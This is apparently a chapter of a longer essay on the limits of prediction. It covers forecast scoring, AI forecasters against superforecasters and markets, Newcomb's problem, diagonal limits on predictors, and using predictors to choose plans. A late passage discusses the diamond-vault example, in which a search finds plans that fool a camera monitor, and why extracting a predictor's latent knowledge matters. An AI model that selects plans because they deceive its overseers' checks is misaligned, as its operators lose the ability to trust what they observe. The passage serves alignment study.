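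The last row shows a limit of the guarantee. Suppose east and west winds are equally common on the 40% days, and the chance of rain is 80% with an east wind and zero with a west wind. A rule that uses wind direction would then beat the forecast for both people, but the theorem covers only rules in the class. If someone adds a test that uses wind direction, the predictor fails it and has to improve.

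The theorem also assumes a fixed supply of cases, so it doesn't cover actions that change the data. For example, it wouldn't apply if the stallholders' choices somehow affected the rain, or if people behaved differently after hearing the forecast. It compares rules for choosing among listed actions, so an omnipredictor, like a market, doesn't invent new designs.

### Calibrated and still uninformative

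Most forecasting contests for AI systems use either log loss or the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, where lower is better. The Brier score has three parts:

$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\sum_v w_v\,(v-r_v)^2}_{\text{calibration error}}\;-\;\underbrace{\sum_v w_v\,(r_v-r)^2}_{\text{resolution}}\;+\;\underbrace{r(1-r)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

A forecaster gives rain a probability of *v* on a share $w_v$ of days. It rains on a share $r_v$ of those days and on a share *r* of all days. *Resolution* measures how well the forecasts separate wet days from dry ones. *Uncertainty* is the same for everyone who forecasts the same events.

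The table applies this to the umbrella example, where uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The overconfident forecaster has the barometer but says 0% instead of 10% and 100% instead of 80%.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says 30% every day | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 54.2 |
| Uses the sky | 0 | 0.060 | 0.150 | 61.3 |
| Uses the barometer, overconfident | 0.014 | 0.076 | 0.148 | 61.5 |
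| Uses the barometer | 0 | 0.076 | 0.134 | 63.4 |

The first forecaster has no calibration error but also no resolution. The overconfident forecaster narrowly beats the well-calibrated one who looks at the sky, but is not epistemically efficient, because anyone who keeps a record can see that the events it gives a 100% chance happen only 80% of the time.

Real AI forecasters have had the same fault. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of eleven analyses by the forecasting website Metaculus, reports that a single formula for adjusting AI systems' stated probabilities improved their Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. The formula adds no information about any event, so the improvement came from correcting a systematic error that people could find.

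The last column uses the scale of the ForecastBench benchmark. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* explains that the scale runs from 0 to 100, where always forecasting 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The formula is 100 × (1 − √Brier). ForecastBench also adjusts its scores for the difficulty of the questions, so the table only illustrates the scale.

### How good AI forecasters are

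The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which asks yes-or-no questions about the future. Half are "dataset" questions that a program generates from records such as share prices and counts of armed conflicts. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and many concern one-off events. The human standard is the median forecast of a group of *superforecasters*, people with outstanding forecasting records.

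In early July 2026, superforecasters still ranked first with an overall score of 69.3, and Lightning Rod's system ranked fourth with 67.7, according to the company's *AI reaches human superforecaster range*. Later that month, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems, from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind, were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system was the first to rank above them on market questions, and 17 entries ranked above them on dataset questions in preliminary results.

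The comparison has a serious weakness, which the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges. The superforecasters last made forecasts in 2024, so the benchmark compares people and machines on different questions and relies on a statistical adjustment to make up for the difference.

Metaculus avoids this problem by giving the same new questions to a team of its professional forecasters and a team of the best AI systems, or "bots". The score is based on the difference in log loss, multiplied by 100, and a negative number means that the bots did worse. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the latest result, published in December, along with the earlier ones:

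| Tournament | Bots' score per question against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference is far too small to be statistically significant (p = 0.935). That p-value implies a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so either team could be somewhat better. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every bot.

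On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest, for the first time. Metaculus users had earlier put the chance of a bot winning that season's cup at 15%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems also came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning system, had spent less than 150 hours on it. The article cautions that the human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best, and that a four-month contest can't test forecasts of events years away.

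These results show AI systems roughly matching the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within months, but they don't yet show superhuman forecasting. According to the same article, a report from superforecasters costs more than $10,000 and takes a week, while an AI forecast costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

### Against the market price

On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters can see the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined how much forecasters improve on that price. By mid-August, a system that repeated the price would have scored about 70.9. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi 76.6, but three quarters of the entries on the leaderboard scored no higher than that system would have.

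Dominus also ran a stricter test against the price on the day the forecasts were due, which was ten days more recent. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than that price, and none did significantly better once the test allowed for the number of comparisons. Without that allowance, Cassi and the superforecasters both beat the price. Dominus considers it fair to omit the allowance for these two because other people had singled them out beforehand. That is a good argument for the superforecasters, who were always the benchmark's human standard, but a weaker one for Cassi, which attracted attention because of its rank on the same leaderboard.

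Most AI forecasters predict less accurately than the market price, which is some evidence that market prices are still efficient relative to them. A few people claim to have beaten the markets with AI. The Hindustan Times article reports that a developer at the AI forecasting company Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. This could be luck. A gambler who makes only fair bets has at most one chance in 55,000 of multiplying a stake that much, but up to 18 in a million such gamblers would be expected to do it. The developer's return was only the sixth-best in Kalshi's history. Another company, FutureSearch, reported a more ordinary gain of 6% in about three months on $100,000.

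If the larger profit did come from skill, it also shows how prices become efficient. When Astral Codex Ten asked the developer whether he could multiply his money by the same factor again, he said no, because his AI had already taken most of the easy profits and similar systems were competing for the rest.

### How much room is left

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are sceptical of near-term superintelligence, predict that AI will never meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. They think most of the remaining error is irreducible and that people are already close to the limit. If they are right, even a superintelligence would do little better than today's superforecasters on these questions.

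Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* gives odds of about 70 to 30 that AI will go well beyond top human forecasters. The opposing case comes from a 2010 study co-written by Daniel Reeves, in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports and 6% on box office revenue. The essay replies that forecasts of matches can't improve much because sports leagues deliberately keep their teams evenly matched. It adds that geopolitical forecasters have already removed about three times as much uncertainty as the sports results suggest is possible.

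The essay then guesses at the limit of forecasting accuracy by assuming that the remaining gains will resemble earlier ones in forecasting or in chess. If a market gives a 50% chance to an event that later happens, the best possible AI would on average give it 54% under the most cautious guess and 62% under the boldest. The author calls these figures rough, and the chess comparison in particular is weak evidence of how predictable wars are.

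An average of 54% may be a bigger improvement than it sounds. A calibrated AI could reach it by saying 64% on half of such markets and 36% on the other half, since 0.64² + 0.36² is about 0.54. Someone who used those forecasts to bet on 100 markets in turn, each time staking the fraction of their money that maximizes long-run growth, would typically end up with about fifty times what they started with if the prices stayed at 50%.

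A record of forecasts and outcomes can't establish the limit of forecasting accuracy. Before anyone owned a barometer, the 60% forecast in the umbrella example passed every test that people could run, and the remaining uncertainty looked irreducible. A forecaster that passes every existing test may still have room to improve, which a new test could prove. More information may improve forecasts more than further thought would. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a live test in which an AI system's Brier score was 3.6 times worse when it couldn't search for news.

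### From better forecasts to better strategy

Good forecasts turn into good strategy most directly in betting. The market lists the options and the payoffs, so a gambler who knows the probabilities needs only a little arithmetic. Most strategic questions don't come with the options and payoffs listed, and *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), whose author works with Preseen, suggests that using accurate forecasts may now be harder than producing them.

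A strategist mainly needs *conditional* forecasts, which are predictions of what will happen if someone takes a given action. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which draws on conversations at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts there thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions but had no firm measurements.

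Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose 100 of 1,000 companies are in trouble. Of these, 80 hire a rescue consultant, who cuts their risk of bankruptcy from 50% to 40%. Of the 900 healthy companies, 20 hire one, and the risk for healthy companies is 1% with or without a consultant. Among the companies that hire a consultant, 32% go bankrupt, compared with 2% of the others. A director who asked a perfect predictor for the chance of bankruptcy with and without a consultant would get these figures and would probably decide against hiring one, even though consultants lower the risk for companies in trouble.

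The director needs a *causal* forecast, which compares the same company with and without the consultant. Asking only about companies in trouble would give the right comparison here, 40% against 50%. Astral Codex Ten suggests that AI forecasters could restrict the question by many conditions at once, which would be far too laborious for people. This method works only if the conditions include everything that affects both the decision and the result, and nobody has yet studied how well it works in practice. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI systems on Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

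Forecasters have also been unusually bad at predicting AI itself. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics that year. Astral Codex Ten counts this forecast among their failures. They may have been unlucky, or the usual method of starting from historical frequencies may work poorly in a field that changes so fast.

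Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten asked two AI forecasters about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, which his allies were spending heavily to promote. One gave it a 1% chance and the other 2.2%. He kept supporting the campaign because he thought the question was probably too unusual for the forecasters to be reliable. But he could have accepted both numbers and still supported it. If the treaty would be valuable enough, raising its chance from 1% to 2% might be the best use of the money, and neither forecast estimated how much the campaign would change the odds.

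## Newcomb's problem: predicting a person's choice

Most questions in forecasting tournaments concern events that involve many people, such as elections and wars. Newcomb's problem, a well-known puzzle in philosophy, involves a predictor with a narrower task, which is to predict what one person will choose. People often describe this predictor as almost godlike, but the puzzle also works with a less powerful one.

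### The Being and its two boxes

The physicist William Newcomb invented the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). A Being that is almost certain to predict your choice correctly presents you with two boxes. The first contains $1,000, and the second contains either $1 million or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the second. The Being has already made its prediction. It put the million in the second box if it expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected you to take both.

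In a letter that Martin Gardner printed in his Scientific American column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), Nozick suggested that the Being might be God, or a graduate student from another planet who measures people's brains to test a theory of human psychology. The student would need to be good only at predicting this kind of choice. Filling the box takes no intelligence, since a simple machine could do it by following the rule.

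The Being doesn't even have to predict very well. Suppose you treat your own choice as evidence of what the Being predicted, and let *p* be the chance that its prediction is correct, whichever choice you make. The expected winnings are then

$$\text{one box: } 1{,}000{,}000\,p\qquad\qquad\text{both boxes: } 1{,}000+1{,}000{,}000\,(1-p)$$

The two are equal when *p* is 0.5005, so taking one box has the higher expected value if the Being is right more than 50.05% of the time. Many of the magazine's readers sent in the same calculation. As Nozick pointed out, it assumes every extra dollar is worth the same to you. Others reject it altogether because your choice can't change what is already in the box, but their objection doesn't depend on how intelligent the Being is.

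The calculation also assumes that the Being is equally accurate about both kinds of people. Of the 126 readers who chose a side, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both. A machine that predicted "one box" for everybody would be right about 71% of them, but it would always put the million in the box, so your choice would tell you nothing about the contents. If the Being correctly predicts a share *a* of the people who take one box and a share *b* of those who take both, then taking one box has the higher expected value when

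$$a+b>1.001$$

For the machine, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, so it falls just short. A friend who was right about 60% of each group would be less accurate overall but would easily pass, with expected winnings of $600,000 for one box and $401,000 for both. Newcomb's problem therefore needs a predictor that can tell the two groups apart slightly better than chance, which takes far less than superintelligence.

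### Coins and contrarians

Getting from 60% to nearly 100% is much harder, and more intelligence may not be enough. Suppose someone makes 10% of their choices by tossing a fair coin after the Being has made its prediction. Even if the Being predicts every other choice correctly, it will get half of the coin tosses wrong, so it can be right at most 95% of the time.

A predictor that knows which choices the coin will settle has an average log loss of 0.1 bits per choice. Without that knowledge, it does best by giving 95% to the choice the person would make without a coin, for an average loss of 0.29 bits. It is right equally often in both cases, but only in the first can it lower its confidence specifically for the choices the coin settles. If the brain sometimes amplifies atomic noise, as Heninger and Johnson think it may, there could be a similar limit on predicting people even when they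 don't use a coin.

In Nozick's version of the puzzle, the Being leaves the second box empty if it expects you to decide at random. It therefore has to predict only that you will toss a coin, not how the coin will land. If it foresees the toss, you win either $1,000 or nothing, an average of $500.

One of Gardner's readers, the physicist George Fredericks, argued that the Being was physically impossible. Light that reaches your eyes just before you choose could affect your decision, and the Being can't know about all of it in advance, because no information travels faster than light. This is a good argument against a Being that is certain to be right, but a weak one against a Being that is usually right, since most of what people see in their last few seconds of thought doesn't change their minds.

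A more serious problem arises if the person can find out what the Being predicted. Suppose the second box is made of glass, so that you can see whether the million is there. You could follow any of four simple rules:

| Your rule | If you see the million | If you see an empty box | Which prediction would be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take one box | Take one | Take one | "One box" |
| Always take both | Take both | Take both | "Both boxes" |
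| Do what the Being predicted | Take one | Take both | Either |
| Do the opposite | Take both | Take one | Neither |

The fourth person defeats the Being every time. This is a *diagonal argument*, a kind of proof that constructs something different from every item on a list. The Being may know exactly what this person would do in each case, but its prediction will be wrong whichever way it fills the box. Acting like this takes no intelligence, but it can be expensive, because someone who takes only an empty box gets nothing.

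Announcing probabilities doesn't help the Being predict someone who always chooses the option it called less likely. Its log loss will be at least 1 bit per choice, no better than for a coin toss, even though the person is following a simple rule.

The Being can avoid the problem by keeping its prediction secret, as it does in the original puzzle. A second predictor that stayed silent could also be right every time, by working out what the first would announce and predicting the opposite. The third rule creates the reverse problem, in which a forecast comes true because somebody heard it. This problem matters more for a predictor that gives advice.

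### Every computable predictor can fail

Shane Legg, co-author of the Legg-Hutter measure, applied the diagonal argument to predictors in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). A predictor here is a program that reads any finite string of 0s and 1s and always outputs a guess at the next symbol. Legg gives it unlimited time, memory and data. A predictor *learns* an infinite sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes on it.

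For any such predictor, another program can generate a sequence that the predictor always gets wrong. The program runs the predictor, adds the opposite of its guess to the string, and repeats. For example, suppose a predictor guesses whichever symbol has been more common so far, or 0 if there is a tie. The program then generates 101010…, a pattern that most people would see at once, and the predictor gets every symbol wrong.

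A predictor that always expected the symbol to change would soon predict this sequence correctly. But if its first guess is 0, it gets every symbol wrong in the even simpler sequence 111111…. Guessing at random doesn't help either, because the program can estimate how likely each guess is and output the less likely symbol, so the predictor does no better than chance.

Legg uses this result to show that very powerful predictors must be complex. The complexity *K* of a sequence or a predictor is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. The nemesis sequence ω needs only the predictor's own program plus a few instructions for reversing the guesses, say *c* bits. Now suppose a predictor *p* can learn every sequence with a complexity of at most *n*. It can't learn ω, so ω must be more complex than that:

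$$n<K(\omega)\le K(p)+c,\qquad\text{so}\qquad K(p)>n-c$$

For example, a predictor that can learn every sequence that a program of up to a million bits can generate must be at least about a million bits long. Legg also proves that about 41 extra bits, plus a fixed number of bits, would be enough.

A simple predictor can still learn some very complicated sequences. For example, a predictor that always guesses 0 eventually succeeds on any sequence that is all 0s from some point on, however complicated its beginning. The theorem rules out only a short program that learns every sequence up to a high level of complexity.

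Neither result applies to Solomonoff's predictor, because no computer can run it. That exemption probably wouldn't extend to a superintelligence. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that every physical machine, however intelligent, can compute only what an ordinary computer could compute with enough time and memory. This claim about physics is well supported but unproven.

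The theorem shows that a nemesis sequence exists, but a predictor may never meet one. To produce one without hearing the predictions, a person would have to run the predictor's program and finish in time to do the opposite. Legg notes that his results also hold when the time needed for each symbol counts towards complexity, because reversing a guess takes almost no extra work. An opponent with a copy of the predictor and an equally fast computer could therefore defeat it, but a person considering the two boxes unaided could not.

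### Two predictors in the same universe

Legg's predictor is not part of the sequence it predicts. In *Physical limits of inference* (2007), the physicist David Wolpert considers predictors that are part of the universe they make predictions about.

He defines an *inference device* by its setup and its conclusion. The setup is everything about how someone has configured the device, including the question they want it to answer. The conclusion is yes or no. A device *infers* a quantity if, for each possible value, some setup guarantees the right answer to "does the quantity have this value?" in every possible history of the universe in which the device has that setup.

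Wolpert proves that every device fails to infer something. For instance, no device can correctly answer "Will your conclusion be no?", because concluding yes makes the correct answer no, and concluding no makes it yes. The question can also be about the outside world. If the present determines the future, we could ask whether tomorrow's universe will be in one of the states that follow from the device concluding no.

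The result doesn't depend on chaos, quantum mechanics or limited computing power, and it holds even if the device's program contains the correct answer. Wolpert concludes that, in this limited sense, Laplace was wrong to think that enough knowledge of the present would make the whole future predictable. This limit would apply to Laplace's intellect if it were part of the universe and had to report its predictions there.

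A similar argument shows that two devices can't both infer each other. Suppose someone sets up device A to report whether B will conclude yes, and device B to report whether A will conclude no. A is right only if the two conclusions match, and B is right only if they differ, so at least one device is wrong.

This argument assumes that both setups can occur together. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) gives a version for *strong* inference, in which setting up one device also fixes the other's setup. It states that no two devices can strongly infer each other.

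These results rule out guaranteed accuracy, but not high accuracy. Two devices could be right about each other 99.99% of the time if awkward questions were rare. One device could also predict the other without fail, as long as the other couldn't do the same. A superintelligence would be in that position if it predicted people and they couldn't predict it.

### Predicting the lives of real families

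Most people don't know what anyone has predicted about them and have no reason to prove it wrong, but their lives are still hard to predict. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known test, the Fragile Families Challenge. The challenge used data from a study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Researchers had interviewed the families at each child's birth and at ages 1, 3, 5 and 9, visited homes, tested the children and questioned their teachers.

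The organisers gave the competing teams 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families. For half of the families, they also released six outcomes measured when the child was 15, and the teams had to predict the same outcomes for the rest. The outcomes were the child's school grades, the child's perseverance ("grit"), the family's material hardship, whether the family had faced eviction, whether the main caregiver had lost a job, and whether the caregiver had taken part in job training. In all, 160 teams submitted valid entries, many using machine learning.

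The score, *R*², is 0 for predicting the average for everybody and 1 for perfect predictions. *The unpredictability of life outcomes* (Salganik and Edin, 2024) reports best scores of 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades, and between 0.03 and 0.06 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.19 means that the typical error (the root of the average squared error) was only 10% smaller than if the team had predicted the average grade for every child.

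The organisers compared these results with a simple regression that used only four variables. Three described the mother when the child was born: her race or ethnicity, her education and whether she was married. The fourth was the same outcome, or a similar one, measured at age 9. The best entries did only slightly better than this regression, and many did worse.

The low scores for events such as eviction need careful interpretation, because a predictor that estimates risk almost perfectly can still score close to zero when an event is rare. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, a later reanalysis, points out that *R*² is hard to compare between common and rare events. Only 6% of families in the training data had faced eviction. Suppose half of all families had a 2% risk of eviction and the other half a 10% risk. A predictor that knew every family's risk exactly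 would score just 0.03, although it could direct help to families with five times the risk of the others.

### Missing information or missing intelligence?

One of the organisers, Sara McLanahan, told Princeton SPIA (2020), the university's school of public affairs, that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories leave out some important variables. To find out more, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families. They divide the average squared error into two parts:

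$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-\hat f(X))^2\big]}_{\text{prediction error}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)\big]}_{\text{irreducible error}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(X)-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X])^2\big]}_{\text{learning error}}$$

*X* is everything the data contain about a child, *Y* is the child's grade average and $\hat f(X)$ is the prediction. Irreducible error comes from differences between children who look identical in the data. Learning error is the gap between the prediction and the true mean of *Y* for such children.

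The interviews suggested several reasons why the most accurate algorithm had been badly wrong about particular children. Grades ran from 1 to 4.

| Child | Predicted | Actual | What the interviews revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bella | 3.06 | 1.50 | Her father died after the age-9 survey, and her mother became depressed |
| Charles | 3.15 | 1.75 | He spent that term taking online classes in the basement, where he often played video games |
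| Lola | 3.04 | 3.75 | A neighbour and relatives gave her a lot of help that the surveys hadn't recorded |
| Hennessey | 2.71 | 1.25 | She and her mother fought physically, but the survey's lowest answer was "not very close" |

No amount of thought about the survey data would have revealed that Bella's father was going to die. A superintelligence might have seen an illness coming, but only if it could have examined him. For Lola and Hennessey, better questions at age 9 might have been enough. But Lundberg and colleagues could not find a small set of extra questions that they thought would have greatly improved the predictions overall, because what mattered differed so much from child to child.

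These stories are plausible explanations, but they can't show how much of the error was irreducible. Many children lose a parent and still get good grades, and it is easier to find a cause after learning the result. To reduce the risk of hindsight bias, the main interviewer didn't know the child's predicted or actual grades until the end of the interview.

Missing information contributes to learning error as well as irreducible error, because a predictor also needs enough other cases to learn from. In the Challenge, the teams had grades for only 2,121 children. Lundberg and colleagues calculate that even if an expert cut the variables to 1,000 and considered only their separate effects and their effects in pairs, a model would have 500,500 numbers to estimate. Even an ideal learner would be unsure about most of them. More intelligence directly fixes predictions that fail because the predictor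 makes poor use of what it knows, but not those that fail because it knows too little about the person or about similar people.

The Challenge provides some evidence that poor use of the data wasn't the main problem. The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were much closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, and they tended to be wrong about the same families. But all the teams had the same small sample and the methods of 2017, so they may have shared a weakness. A modern AI system with broader knowledge of how children's lives unfold might predict more accurately from the same answers.

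### Predicting choices in the laboratory

Choices in psychology experiments are much easier to predict than six years of family life. Participants usually choose soon after reading the instructions, which leaves little time for anything unexpected to happen, and researchers can collect the same kind of choice from thousands of other people.

In *Centaur* (2024), Binz, Akata and colleagues used such data to build a general model of human choices. They published the final version of the paper in 2025 as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. Most psychological models cover only one kind of task. Prospect theory, for example, describes how people make choices but not how they learn or plan. To cover many tasks, Binz and colleagues further trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, on a collection of experiments called Psych-101.

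*Not Even Wrong* (Pirolli, 2025), a critical commentary, reports that the collection contains more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 tasks. That is about 170 choices per person, whereas the Challenge had one set of outcomes for each family. Pirolli also reports that Centaur outperformed every existing model designed for a single task.

This is a strong result, but it doesn't show that Centaur is a near-perfect predictor. The specialised models may themselves have been far from the limit on how well people's choices can be predicted, and finding that limit would require an estimate of the irreducible uncertainty in those choices.

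The critics mainly dispute what Centaur explains. Binz and colleagues presented it as a step towards a unified theory of the mind, and Pirolli says they made a stronger claim in the first version than in the published one. He argues that Centaur leads away from such a theory, towards a model of behaviour with no cognition in it. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts that Centaur predicts some participants' decisions well, but raises theoretical concerns about taking this as a sign that it works like a human mind.

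This criticism needn't matter for Newcomb's Being, which only has to fill the box correctly, however it reaches its prediction. But it could matter if the Being relied on a model like Centaur in a new situation, such as a choice involving a million dollars, which few experiments offer. A model that has only learned the patterns in typical experiments may be less reliable there than one that has captured how people decide.

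## An adviser that only predicts: from forecasts to plans

Newcomb's Being needs only a forecast, because a fixed rule determines how it fills the box. Someone who wanted to use a near-perfect predictor to cure a disease or run a company would have no such rule. The obvious method is to list the possible plans, use the predictor to forecast the results of each, and carry out the one with the best forecast. If this worked, they could get a superintelligence's results from a system that only predicts.

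### Too many plans to ask about

A plan with 20 yes-or-no decisions has about a million versions. A predictor that answered a billion queries a second would check them all in about a thousandth of a second. With 100 decisions there are about 10^30 versions, and the same predictor would need about 4 × 10^13 years, almost 3,000 times the age of the universe.

Good plans also react to events, which greatly increases the number of possible plans. Suppose a yes-or-no observation follows each of 20 decisions, and each decision can depend on all the observations before it. A complete plan must then specify a choice for about a million situations, and the number of such plans has about 316,000 digits.

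The owner can avoid listing them by asking again after every step, as in steering a chaotic system. But the result of today's step depends on what the owner does tomorrow, which depends on tomorrow's forecast. The predictor therefore has to predict its own later answers, much as Self-AIXI does.

A large plan is easy to optimize if each decision raises or lowers the result by an amount that doesn't depend on the others. With 100 such decisions, the owner can start with any plan, change one decision at a time and find the best plan with 101 queries. This fails when decisions interact. An island town might gain nothing from a dock without a ferry, or from a ferry without a dock, but a great deal from having both. Starting with neither, anyone who tested one change at a time would reject both.

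So the owner needs a source of good proposals. Suppose only one of the 10^30 plans is worth having, and an adviser proposes plans in which each decision has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others. About one proposal in 38,000 would be the right plan. At 95%, it would be about one in 170, and the predictor could check that many in an instant. But such an adviser already knows most of the answer, and the ability to judge plans doesn't automatically provide that knowledge. The chess network that played without search avoided this problem because the rules gave it a short list of legal moves.

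### What records of past choices leave open

Even with a short list of plans, the predictor may lack the evidence to compare them. The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that missing data create problems that neither more data of the same kind nor faster computers can solve.

Suppose half the patients with some illness took a drug, and 60% of those patients recovered. How many would have recovered if everyone had taken it? The half who took the drug contribute 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Nobody observed what the drug would have done for the other half, so they could contribute anything from 0 to 0.5:

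$$0.5\times 0.6=0.3\ \ \le\ \ \text{recovery if everyone takes the drug}\ \ \le\ \ 0.3+0.5=0.8$$

The range is 50 percentage points wide because 50% of the patients didn't take the drug. Records of another million patients would give a more precise estimate of the 60%, but the range would stay just as wide.

The records can't even show whether the drug helps. If 40% of the patients who didn't take it recovered, then between 20% and 70% of all patients would have recovered if nobody had taken it. Giving the drug to everyone instead of no one could therefore lower the recovery rate by up to 40 points or raise it by up to 60. For any such records, the range of possible effects is 100 points wide and includes zero.

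A low response rate can leave the result of an election poll almost completely uncertain. In a May 2024 poll that Dominitz and Manski discuss, 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people the pollsters approached had responded. Without any assumption about the people who didn't respond, his support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%.

Assumptions narrow the range. If the patients who didn't take the drug would have responded exactly like those who did, the answer is 60%. If their recovery rate would have been within 10 points of the others', the answer is between 55% and 65%. The drawback is that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible, which Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility". A randomised trial makes the strongest assumption believable, because a lottery decides who takes the drug, but someone other than the predictor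 has to run the trial.

A Bayesian predictor would still give a single number, because it starts with prior probabilities for how the other patients would have responded. Dominitz and Manski object that there is often little credible basis for choosing a prior. They also reject Occam's razor, which AIXI relies on, because they know of no serious reason to think that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. If they are right, the predictor's number depends partly on an arbitrary prior, and a faster computer would not change that.

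The owner may then have to decide without a trustworthy number. Suppose an earlier trial showed that an older drug cures 50% of all these patients. Someone who wants the best worst case will choose the older drug, because the new one might cure only 30%. Someone who wants to limit *regret*, the shortfall from the choice that turns out to be best, will prefer the new drug, because its regret is at most 20 points, compared with 30 for the older one. Giving the new drug to 60% of patients and the older one to the rest limits the regret to 12 points. If a lottery picks the 60%, the treatment also serves as a randomised trial, and next year's range will be much narrower.

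Dominitz and Manski see no sign that current machine learning will find better assumptions than people do. Their main evidence is that published methods usually fill gaps in the data with artificial values, assuming the missing cases resemble the observed ones. This is a fair criticism of common statistical tools, but weaker evidence about a system that also understands pharmacology. Such a system might work out from a drug's chemistry that the drug can't help people with a certain gene, and find in other records that most of the remaining patients carry it. Dominitz and Manski accept that a different kind of data can narrow the range, and don't rule out that a future AI will find a better approach.

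### Choosing the best forecast also selects errors

Suppose the owner has a million candidate plans, of which 10 are excellent. The predictor rates all 10 as excellent, but it also wrongly gives that rating to 1 in every 10,000 of the others, or about 100 plans. A plan picked at random from these 110 has only about a 9% chance of being excellent, even though the predictor rated 99.99% of all the plans correctly.

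This fault barely affects log loss. If the predictor gives each of the 110 plans a 99% chance of being excellent, each of the 100 mistakes adds a loss of 6.6 bits. Averaged over a million plans, the mistakes together add less than a thousandth of a bit per plan. A predictor can therefore be nearly perfect by the usual measure and still mislead an owner who looks only at its highest forecasts.

A predictor calibrated on these 110 plans would give each a 9% chance, and the owner would know to test them further. Good calibration on everyday questions doesn't guarantee good calibration on these plans, because a search picks out the unusual plans whose forecasts are too high. The guarantee for omnipredictors doesn't help either, because it covers cases like those in the test data, and these plans are unusual.

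Comparing more plans makes the exaggeration worse. Suppose all the plans are equally good and the forecasts of their value have independent errors, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the highest of 10 forecasts will be about 1.5 points too high, and the highest of a million about 4.9.

Better proposals help here too. If 1 in 100 proposals is excellent instead of 1 in 100,000, then 10,000 proposals include 100 excellent plans, and the predictor wrongly rates only about one other plan as excellent. So 99% of the plans it rates as excellent really are.

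*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) discusses a similar problem that arises even when every forecast is correct. In its example, which comes from Paul Christiano and colleagues, an owner wants to keep a diamond in a vault, and a predictor forecasts what a camera there will show. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen in front of the camera, the camera may show the same picture as if the diamond were still in place. Suppose that, among a million plans, 10 keep the diamond safe and 100 lead to its theft behind a convincing screen. The predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will show the diamond in place under all 110, so a plan picked from them at random again works about 9% of the time, and a better predictor wouldn't change this.

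More cameras would expose some bad plans, but a large enough search may find others that look good on every camera. Christiano and colleagues therefore wanted to extract the predictor's *latent knowledge*, the information it holds internally about where the diamond is. Hubinger and colleagues agree that anyone using a predictor directly for planning would probably need some of this knowledge.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

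The discussion so far has assumed that forecasts have no effect on events. In "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", a 2019 story by the researcher Abram Demski, a start-up is building a machine that will answer everyone's questions about the future. An intern points out that the machine can't be a passive observer, because if it forecasts that shares will rise, people will buy them and they will rise. Sometimes any of several forecasts would come true if the machine announced it, so the machine must choose one. The inventor suggests that it could pick at random, but the intern replies that the fate of companies and even nations may depend on the choice.

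According to the survey *Performative Prediction* (2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued early in his career that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. A forecast of a traffic jam can do the same, because drivers who expect the jam avoid the road. In 1954, Herbert Simon replied that some forecast will still be right after people react to it, as long as small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the outcome. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani made the same argument that year.

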